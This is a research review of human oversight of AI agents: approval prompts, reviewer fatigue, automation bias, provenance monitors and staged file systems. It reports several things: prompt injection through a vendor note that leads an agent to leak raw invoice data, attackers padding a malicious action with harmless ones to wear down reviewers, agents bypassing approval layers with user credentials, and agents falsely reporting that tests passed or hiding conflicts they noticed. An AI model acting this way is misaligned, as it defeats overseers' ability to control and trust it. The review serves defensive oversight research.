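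The design depends on keeping the login away from the agent, which the evaluation didn't test. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run shell commands with access to the user's credentials, so the agent could bypass the adapter and merge the change directly. Even if the agent can't access the login, the adapter, like any approval layer, can't verify that the reviewer made the right decision.

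## What people can judge from an approval request

Only the user knows some of the information a reviewer needs to make the right decision. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is about to delete all the temporary files in a project. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works, which no model can know unless someone tells it. The rest of the information is about what the agent has already done, which the reviewer usually learns only from the request.

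### An approved recipient and an ordinary file name

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

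The user has allowed the agent to send email and has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. But the email would contain exactly the data that the user said must not leave. To notice this, a reviewer would need several facts:

| What the reviewer needs to know | Answer in this case | Does a typical prompt show it? |
|---|---|---|
| What will the agent do? | Email `report.csv` to the auditor | Usually |
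| What did the user allow? | Totals only | No |
| What did the agent make the file from? | Raw invoice rows | No |
| Can anyone undo it? | No | No |

The sample Claude Code prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows the command but no history of the task. Cloudscape, Amazon's design system for web interfaces, allows even less detail. Its suggested title for an agent's tool request is "Allow tool-name?", and the description is optional. A dialog for the auditor's email that followed this pattern could show little more than "Allow send_email?"

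Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the call to earlier steps. A transfer to a forbidden recipient is a local violation, visible in the call itself. The invoice case also differs from a command with hidden effects, because the email does only what the prompt says it will do.

A careful reviewer could open the attachment and see the forbidden raw rows. Opening the attachment would not help if it were a mailing list that the agent had compiled from customers who had refused marketing, because the list would look like any other.

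Harm of this kind can occur without an attacker. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduces 600 office tasks in which every page is truthful and harmless on its own. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C. According to Mei's client record, on another page, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The final screen shows only an ordinary booking to confirm.

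People judged these cases well when they had all the facts but could not judge them from one page. Two annotators read the complete tasks for a sample of 36 such conflicts. Neither would have carried out any of the harmful versions, and they would have completed the harmless versions in 71 of 72 judgments. When annotators saw only single pages, which resemble approval prompts, they flagged 2 of 144 pages from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones. Two annotators are a very small sample, but the tasks are simple enough that most people would probably do the same.

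### What reviewers go by

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer permission requests. They then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 32% said they check which file the request names, and 25% said they concentrate on the command or title.

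Participants described sensible rules of thumb for judging requests. Nearly all (98%) said they are more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 67% are less likely to approve a request that doesn't fit the task. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These are self-reports from volunteers, many of whom the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, so actual behaviour may be less careful.

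The invoice request would pass most of these tests even if the reviewer applied them faithfully. Reading the invoices changes nothing, and the task requires it. The user asked for an email to the auditor, and the named file looks right. The problem is how these three acceptable steps combine, and a reviewer who considers one request at a time has no reason to connect them.

### The same decisions with four displays

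Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval request would help reviewers. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers, 20 on each of four interfaces. After two practice trials, each person decided on 12 proposals from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The study collected 960 decisions, with 120 on harmful proposals and 120 on legitimate ones for each interface.

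The first interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps.

The fourth, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but arranged them differently. It began with the user's restriction, word for word, followed by the file's history, with the relevant steps highlighted, and the exact pending action. A statement directly above the decision buttons connected the file's history to the pending action. For the invoices, it read "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and added that the email would transfer the file to the approved auditor. The reviewer could open the steps behind the statement. The ledger did not label the action a violation, so the reviewer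 still had to compare it with the restriction.

| Interface | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals approved | Median time per decision | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

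With only a short description, reviewers approved 66 of 120 harmful proposals. When the interface gave them more information, they approved 39. Arranging the same information around the proposed action's consequence reduced this to 29, so most of the improvement came from the added information.

After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimate that the ledger lowered harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. This estimate is uncertain. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no effect.

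Reviewers became better at distinguishing harmful proposals from legitimate ones. Harmful approvals fell by 37 between the short description and the ledger, while approvals of legitimate proposals fell by 7, from 110 to 103, with a drop at every step. This comparison matters because an interface can also reduce harmful approvals by making people refuse everything. Reviewers' scores on understanding the proposals also rose, from 57.1% to 81.7%.

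The better decisions took about twice as long and felt more demanding. Decisions were about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, although the interval for this difference comes very close to zero. Reported workload was about the same for both.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a long chain, and suggest showing the chain itself. Thirty decisions may be too few to support that explanation. Seven of 30 is close to the ledger's overall rate, so the unusual result is that reviewers did better with the log on these cases than on others.

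The participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and the researchers did not publish a plan for their analysis before collecting the data. Half of the proposals were harmful, a far larger share than in ordinary work. If only 10 of 1,000 proposals were harmful, then at the ledger's rates reviewers would refuse about 140 legitimate proposals and seven or eight harmful ones. They would probably start to refuse fewer proposals, and might then miss more of the harmful ones.

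### Working out what a file came from

The ledger's statement requires a program that can trace where `report.csv` came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that works in three stages:

1. A recorder logs the tool calls that the agent actually makes, with their arguments and effects. It never relies on the agent's description of them.
2. A tracker keeps a graph of which files the agent derived or copied from which others, and who has access to them.
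3. Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect, compares it with the user's restriction, and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete.

The tracker's main rule concerns new files. If the agent writes a file *z* from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

ancestry(*z*) ⊇ ancestry(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(*x*ₖ).

The new file inherits the ancestors of everything the agent used to make it, even if nothing from some of those inputs ended up in it. The rule is deliberately cautious, so that the monitor does not lose track of sensitive data when the agent passes it through a file with a harmless name. But a correct file of totals also descends from the raw invoice rows, so ancestry alone can't show whether a file meets a restriction such as "summary totals only". The monitor also has to check how the agent derived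 the file.

None of the 21 products that Wang and colleagues reviewed let users label data sources by how much they trust them. Wang and colleagues think such labels require people to reason about where data comes from in a way that doesn't match how they think about their work. The ledger avoids most of this problem because the software tracks the data, and the user only has to state a restriction in ordinary words.

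The researchers tested the monitor on 120 violating proposals and 120 matching harmless ones. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven, and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts. Cumulative violations were harder for the monitor to detect, as they are for people. It caught 69 of 80, compared with 38 of 40 local ones. The proposals were scripted variations on 24 pairs of templates, so they are less varied than 240 separate cases would be.

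The monitor can also act as a gate that blocks violations and unknowns without asking anyone. The researchers ran agents on tasks containing attacks, once with every proposal approved at the critical point and once with the gate. The gate reduced the share of attacked runs that ended in an unauthorised effect from 43.3% to 5.0% for an agent running Llama-3.1-8B, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for one running Qwen3-8B. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs with the gate. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates without the gate are a poor guide to how often such attacks would succeed against current agents.

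The researchers then removed parts of the monitor and made its job harder, using the Llama agent:

| Version of the monitor | Cumulative violations detected (of 80) | False alerts (of 120) | Runs with unauthorised effects (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without links between files | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without any memory of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 15 | 27 |
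| Complete, against attacks adapted to it | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Complete, with part of the record missing | 51 | 8 | 8 |

Without memory of earlier steps, the monitor was much like a reviewer who sees only the current request, and it detected one in five cumulative violations. When it had general warnings about sensitive actions instead of the user's own words, it detected fewer than half as many violations and raised three times as many false alerts (fourth row).

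The last row probably best matches conditions in a coding agent, whose shell commands can read and write files that the harness never sees. Blocking every unknown kept unauthorised effects low in that test, but the agent's completion rate on legitimate runs fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to the reviewer instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. This would save some legitimate work and use people's judgment on the cases the monitor can't decide.

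Everyone who used the ledger in the study saw correct statements. If the monitor misses a violation in real use, the reviewer sees an orderly screen that omits it, so the rate of harmful approvals would probably be higher than the study's 24.2%.

### Who writes what the reviewer reads

An approval request can combine text from several sources. The harness can copy the command and its arguments directly from the pending call. The tool's supplier writes its name and general description. But a language model has to write any explanation of a command the agent has just composed, because nobody could have written one in advance.

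On the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user called king proposed in *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations* that the AI explain each command in one plain sentence when asking for approval. For `php artisan migrate`, king suggested "Migrating database tables into MySQL". Such explanations would help anyone who can't read commands, and most would be correct.

An agent's explanation is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. One agent ran `prisma migrate diff` to compare two database structures and emptied a website's live database. Its one-sentence explanation would probably have described a comparison, and a reviewer who relied on it would have approved the command. An agent that is following planted instructions might likewise describe `report.csv` as the summary for the auditor.

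In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how well agents describe their own work by comparing the final reports from thousands of real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so much of this omission is unavoidable in a summary.

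Some of the agents' claims had no matching action. One agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared server, but the log contained no such command. The researchers could not tell how common such claims are, because the model they used to check claims agreed poorly with a person who checked the same ones.

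In the same study, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. A reviewer who reads only the agent's text is therefore least likely to learn of a departure from the plan when it is large. The agents wrote these reports after the work, so the figures don't apply directly to approval requests, but the same kind of model would write both.

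An agent may notice a problem and not mention it. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, one version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking or its equivalent in about 15% of runs. In more than four-fifths of those runs, it had described the conflict in its written reasoning before it confirmed. It almost never told the user. Claude and GPT models took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, although most of them left many harmless tasks unfinished.

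Asking the agent for a last check catches only some harmful actions. Zhou and colleagues paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the final page and asked whether the action should go ahead as it stood. The model answered "stop" in 29–45% of harmful tasks when the relevant fact about the person was on that page, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact in an email several screens earlier. An approval request that relies on the agent to recall relevant history can therefore fail for the same reason that the agent proposed the harmful action. A log kept by the harness doesn't depend on the agent's recall.

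### When a clear summary makes people surer than they should be

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make an agent's work easier to check. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web and shows its steps and screenshots. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

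The first study looked at how people check the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a youth price and estimated one, and only three of the participants noticed. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a food order. The participant read this and believed it, but the order contained only two.

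In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they identified 39% of the wrong answers. With a checklist of what a correct answer required and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65%. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, even though the agent had made a mistake in carrying out one of the steps.

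For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface and linked each item to the matching text and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants who correctly spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, although the interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two answers out of 48.

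The paper's averages imply that the new interface did not help people catch more errors. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the small gain in accuracy came from accepting two correct answers that they had rejected with the old one. But their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green check marks may have contributed. The researchers had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own record, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed it as met. The participants were seeing the agent's opinion of its own work, but it looked like an independent check.

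This seems to conflict with the ledger study, in which confidence matched accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log. Differences between the two displays could explain this. The ledger's statements were always correct, came from a record of tool calls and gave no verdict, whereas the check marks gave verdicts that were sometimes wrong. Neither study varied these features separately, so this explanation is untested. Hossain and colleagues warn that reviewers could trust a confident but incorrect statement too much, and they propose testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong statements.

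Correct signals can also mislead people who assume they cover more than they do. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants had been told in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality. They still handed in 43 of 71 such solutions with the defect in place, and for 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

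Participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, so asking reviewers how sure they are would not identify the bad decisions. Time was more informative than confidence, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Skill also seemed to matter. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and the six beginners fixed 17%, though these groups were small. All participants could read and run the code before deciding, which a typical permission prompt doesn't make easy.

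### Assumptions, undo and the meaning of "no"

Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies particularly liked the list of assumptions. In the aquarium task, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price, and only two of the 12 participants had noticed. A request to delete 412 old accounts could list the assumption that "old" means no order since the start of 2024. Even a reviewer who doesn't know the customers can tell at once whether that is what the company meant. But a model would have to write the list, and it could leave out implicit assumptions.

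Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts also show whether anyone can reverse the action and how. Several of their interviewees already try to judge this. One asks the agent for its reason for deleting something and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deleting personally. Information about reversibility should come from the system that holds the data wherever possible. A backup service can report when it last saved the customer table, but the agent may say that a backup exists without having checked.

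A refusal can be as ambiguous as a request. The same interviewee turned down several requests from Codex while fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Users often want the agent to find another route, such as when it can finish the job without a sensitive file. Salerno and colleagues therefore propose separate answers for "you may not read my passwords file" and "do not attempt anything that requires my password". Users can give the first answer through existing prompts, but the second rules out a whole approach, so the layer would need to recognise every other call that serves the same purpose.

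## What repeated requests do to a reviewer's attention

Each reviewer in the ledger study judged 12 proposals, but according to Zhong and colleagues, someone who works with a coding agent may have to answer hundreds of prompts in a single session. Anthropic calls the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue" and reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues cite that figure as an example of such fatigue.

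### What a 93% approval rate shows

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. Claude Code's users refuse more than 1% of requests.

The overall approval rate mixes two different things:

overall rate = (1 − *h*) × *a* + *h* × *u*

Here *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, and *a* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer approves. The last term, *u*, is the unsafe approval rate, the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves. It matters most for safety, but when *h* is small it barely affects the total. Suppose two reviewers each answer 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and each approves 930:

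| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every harmful request | 0 of 10 | 930 of 990 | 93% |
| Catches none | 10 of 10 | 920 of 990 | 93% |

Both reviewers also refuse some harmless requests, as people do when they would prefer that the agent try something else. Anthropic reports the 93% figure without estimating *h* or *u*, so it is consistent with either reviewer.

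Measuring *u* requires knowing which requests are harmful, so researchers can write the requests or plant known harmful ones among real ones. It would be a bad sign if reviewers approved harmful requests about as often as harmless ones, or approved long commands faster than anyone could read them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests also tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time or as tasks become more complex, which could mean the reviewer is deferring more to the agent. But reviewers may also disagree less because the agent has improved, so this trend is hard to interpret without a separate measure of the agent's quality.

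### A simulated day with seven unrequested actions

Yan ran an experiment in August 2026 where it was clear which actions went too far. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions, permanently deleting an old work timesheet or buying a $25 lounge pass.

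Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval.** They allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model-filtered approval.** A model had decided in advance which actions could run. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fitted none of these and ran automatically.

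| | Per-action approval | Model-filtered approval | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Standing rules led to fewer prompts but also less protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model-filtered approval, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most necessary actions went ahead in all three groups.

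People who stop most overreach can still have an approval rate as high as Anthropic's 93%. The per-action group approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the overreach. If only 1% of their requests had been overreach, then at the same rates they would have approved about 93.6% of all requests. The closeness of this number to Anthropic's is a coincidence.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Thirty of the 34 people in the per-action group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach. Some participants might also have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The study therefore measures how often people allow unrequested actions, only some of which would have caused harm.

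The per-action group showed no sign of tiring. They answered the most prompts and blocked the most overreach. They approved 35% of the afternoon's overreach actions and 29% of the evening's. This is a weak test of fatigue, since the two sets of actions differed and the study took only about 11 minutes.

### Why standing rules settled so little

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 standing rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is about to act.

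The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, and their "allow" rules let 15 run. Their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, and participants approved 133 of those. So participants had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. The spending rule, for example, covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody had requested, so "never" would have blocked useful work. In the private information category, however, both actions were overreach, and "never" would have blocked them without affecting the assigned tasks. Of the 35, 23 chose "ask" for that category, though they couldn't have known when they set the rule that both actions would be overreach.

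It is less clear why this group approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about, when the per-action group approved two-fifths. The people most opposed to an action could have already ruled it out, so that they were never asked about it, but this can't explain the whole difference. If participants had also been asked about the 46 overreach actions that their rules settled automatically, and had refused them all, they would still have approved 54% of the total. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. The three groups reported similar levels of control over the assistant, so their sense of control didn't reflect the difference in protection.

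Participants also sometimes approved actions like those they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, they said how an assistant should handle several example actions. In 56 cases, a later overreach action matched an example the participant had answered "never" for, but the participant's rule for its category was "ask". Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Yan points out that they may have reconsidered once they saw the details.

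The study's recruitment was flawed. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group alone, increasing it from 16 usable participants to 35. The later recruits might have differed from the earlier ones, but the gap between standing rules and per-action approval was 25.0 points among the 94 people assigned at random, so the extra recruits did not create it.

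Other limits are harder to check. Participants may have been more relaxed because their own money and messages weren't at stake. The standing-rules group also differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing rules. The model filter performed unusually well, sending every overreach action to the participant, and that arrangement would have looked worse if the filter had let some through.

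### Switching the prompts off

People in Yan's study had to answer the prompts they received, but users of real products can turn prompts off. Turning them off was the most common problem on the user's side in the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Of the 105 reports where user review was a cause, 80 involved automatic approval of the agent's actions and 31 involved an uninformative prompt (a few had both problems).

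Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases to too many prompts, because some users would rather accept the risk than answer hundreds of requests per session. If so, much of the harm from approval fatigue comes from people removing the reviewer altogether. The bug reports can't show how often people click "yes" without reading, since those who do may not mention it.

Some of the uninformative prompts are ones few people would want to read closely. One user asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and the prompt showed a dense line of shell code to check that the file existed, replace the word with `sed -i` (a command that edits files directly) and search for the result. The user chose "Yes, and don't ask again for `sed -i`", which allowed far more than that one replacement.

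In a survey of practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 34% said they skim requests, and 21% said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. But 70% said they pay close attention to permissions, and 22% said they refuse blanket permission because they prefer to be asked each time. Respondents could choose several answers, so the same person may read some requests closely and skim others.

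The interviews suggest several reasons why reviewers pay less attention over time. One person worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. A third approves requests without much thought when rushing to deliver work. Some relax because the agent runs in a sandbox, which is sensible if the sandbox limits the damage.

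Salerno and colleagues conclude that developers of permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. This matters for systems that learn from past answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected decisions from 205 people about what data an imagined assistant could share. Their model predicted these decisions with 85.1% accuracy. But the participants were considering scenarios in a study designed to learn their preferences. A model trained on the clicks of someone rushing to meet a deadline could be just as accurate by mostly predicting approval.

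### Habituation

People tend to respond less to something they encounter repeatedly without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. This probably happens with permission prompts, because approving one rarely leads to harm.

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work comes from code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents in 2025. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone reviews before it enters a project. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last.

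The reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In the same projects, the approval rate for pull requests written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. All four main agents received updates that year, and the study did not measure code quality. They argue that people who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved more while inspecting the code just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. This argument is not very strong, because a comment usually reports a problem, so even a careful reviewer would comment less on better code.

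The median delay between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that could be time spent waiting in a queue, so timing doesn't answer the question either.

Pull requests are also only loosely comparable to permission prompts. A reviewer can spend hours on a pull request and read all of it, and even the later approval rate was far below 93%. A direct test would follow people through hundreds of permission prompts, including some known to be harmful, and measure how the approval rate for the harmful ones changes. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, knew of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions.

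### Automation bias

A reviewer can also go wrong on the first request by giving the machine's recommendation too much weight, which researchers call automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students each completed eight simulated flights. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges, and press the correct button whenever an event occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding.

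The aid was right 94% of the time. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. They still made two kinds of error:

- **Missed events.** The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.
- **Wrong instructions followed.** Six times, the aid told students to do something that the gauges or the map contradicted. They followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one.

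The students did not overestimate the aid's accuracy. On average, they guessed that it was right about 82% of the time, so a general warning that a system makes mistakes may do little to stop people following it. The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it.

An agent's request puts the reviewer in a similar position, because the agent has already recommended the action and the reviewer has to look elsewhere for a reason to refuse. Studies of agents have not isolated this effect. Neither the four-interface study by Hossain and colleagues nor Yan's study had a comparison group that decided what to do without an agent's proposal. Some of the bad approvals may reflect deference to the agent, but the experiments can't show how many.

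### Rare targets

Harmful requests are also easy to miss because they are rare. The best evidence for this comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw showed cancer. Later, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in one session of about three hours, where half the cases showed cancer.

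The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. Of the 15 cancers they missed in normal work, all six readers found seven in the session. False alarms were somewhat less common in normal work (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. These results fit earlier laboratory findings that people who rarely see a target become quicker to decide nothing is there.

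The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study and that no patient's treatment depended on it. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, so it probably doesn't explain why they did better in that session.

Mind wandering is one explanation for misses of this kind. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of the displays, and concluded that it was the main reason people missed the rarer targets.

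The agent experiments have not tested this effect, because harmful requests were common in all of them. Half of the proposals in the four-interface study were harmful, and 39% of the actions in Yan's study were overreach. Neither study varied these shares. If reviewers of agents behave like the radiologists, they will miss a larger share of harmful requests at work than they did in these experiments.

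Making the reviewer wait before answering might not help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier laboratory work and reports that the problem persisted when people were forced to wait, and also when they were shown which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

### The case for a few important requests

Approval prompts still stop some unintended actions. Without any safeguard, all seven overreach actions in Yan's study would have run. Per-action approval stopped about four of them, and each decision took people around eight seconds. Practitioners also say they are more attentive when the stakes are higher, and 64% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents look more closely when a request is unexpected. Anthropic built a model reviewer to replace most prompts, but describes the reviewer as arguably a step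 backwards for people who check every action carefully.

These observations support asking less often and saving prompts for important actions. Turan used a simulation to show how fewer requests could make an agent safer. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. With each further request, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, about two-thirds of which were dangerous, meaning that they needed approval or should never run. When the reviewer was asked about all 125, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. When the reviewer was asked only about the 64% with the highest risk scores, 42% got through, even though some dangerous actions ran without a prompt.

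An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, when the layer required approval for 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it required approval for 26% of them, the tactic did not work until there were roughly 100 harmless actions.

Turan states that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that nobody fitted the fatigue curve to real people. Yan's experiment does not support the idea that fewer prompts make people more careful. The model-filtered group had 10 prompts instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach. That difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

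The screening study suggests a different reason to ask less often. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and fixed rules let 900 harmless ones run without a prompt. The share of harmful requests among those the reviewer sees then rises from 1% to 10%, which should make them easier to notice. This only helps if the rules let through so few harmful requests that the reviewer's improved attention more than makes up for them.

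A company could also make harmful requests seem less rare by planting test requests. Many countries require airport scanners to insert images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags and notify the screener afterwards. Becker and colleagues tested the idea with 102 students who searched for the letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10% of the real displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays with feedback, the students found more of the Ts in the real ones, with no significant increase in false alarms.

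An approval layer could likewise show an occasional harmful request that it would never execute. The company could then estimate directly how often its reviewers approve harmful requests, which it can't do from the 93% figure. The planted requests would have to resemble the real dangers, though, because in Becker and colleagues' later experiments the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones. A reviewer who practises on planted deletions may therefore not get better at spotting a leak.

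Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, but they did not test either measure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that the reviewer be someone who does not benefit from the output. A programmer working alone with an agent can't follow that advice, because the person answering the prompts is also waiting for the job to finish.

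## Undo, confinement and model reviewers

A programmer working alone with an agent can still reduce how many of its actions need approval. If software holds back the agent's changes, the programmer can check the results instead of approving every step. Sandboxes and narrow credentials limit the damage a mistake can do, and a second model can answer most of the approval prompts.

### Staging changes until someone commits them

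Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files. If a project's `make clean` step deletes the source code along with the build folder, the command runs under YoloFS without an approval prompt. The source code disappears from the agent's view, but the real files remain on disk.

YoloFS does this with three records:

1. A store holds the contents of every file the agent creates or changes.
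2. A map gives the current source of each affected path, which can be the store, one of the original files, or nowhere. Deleting `src/` sets its entry to "nowhere".
3. A journal lists every change to the map in order.

After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal, and this marker serves as a snapshot. If the agent writes to the same file again, YoloFS saves a new copy and keeps the old one. The agent also receives a list of what the command created, changed and deleted. If the list includes the source code, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. The agent can't commit anything. At the end of the session, the user reviews the overall changes and commits them, discards them or leaves them for later.

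Git gives programmers a kind of undo, but it tracks only the files in one repository and skips those the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. It also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and the developer who lost 48,218 files in September lost that history too.

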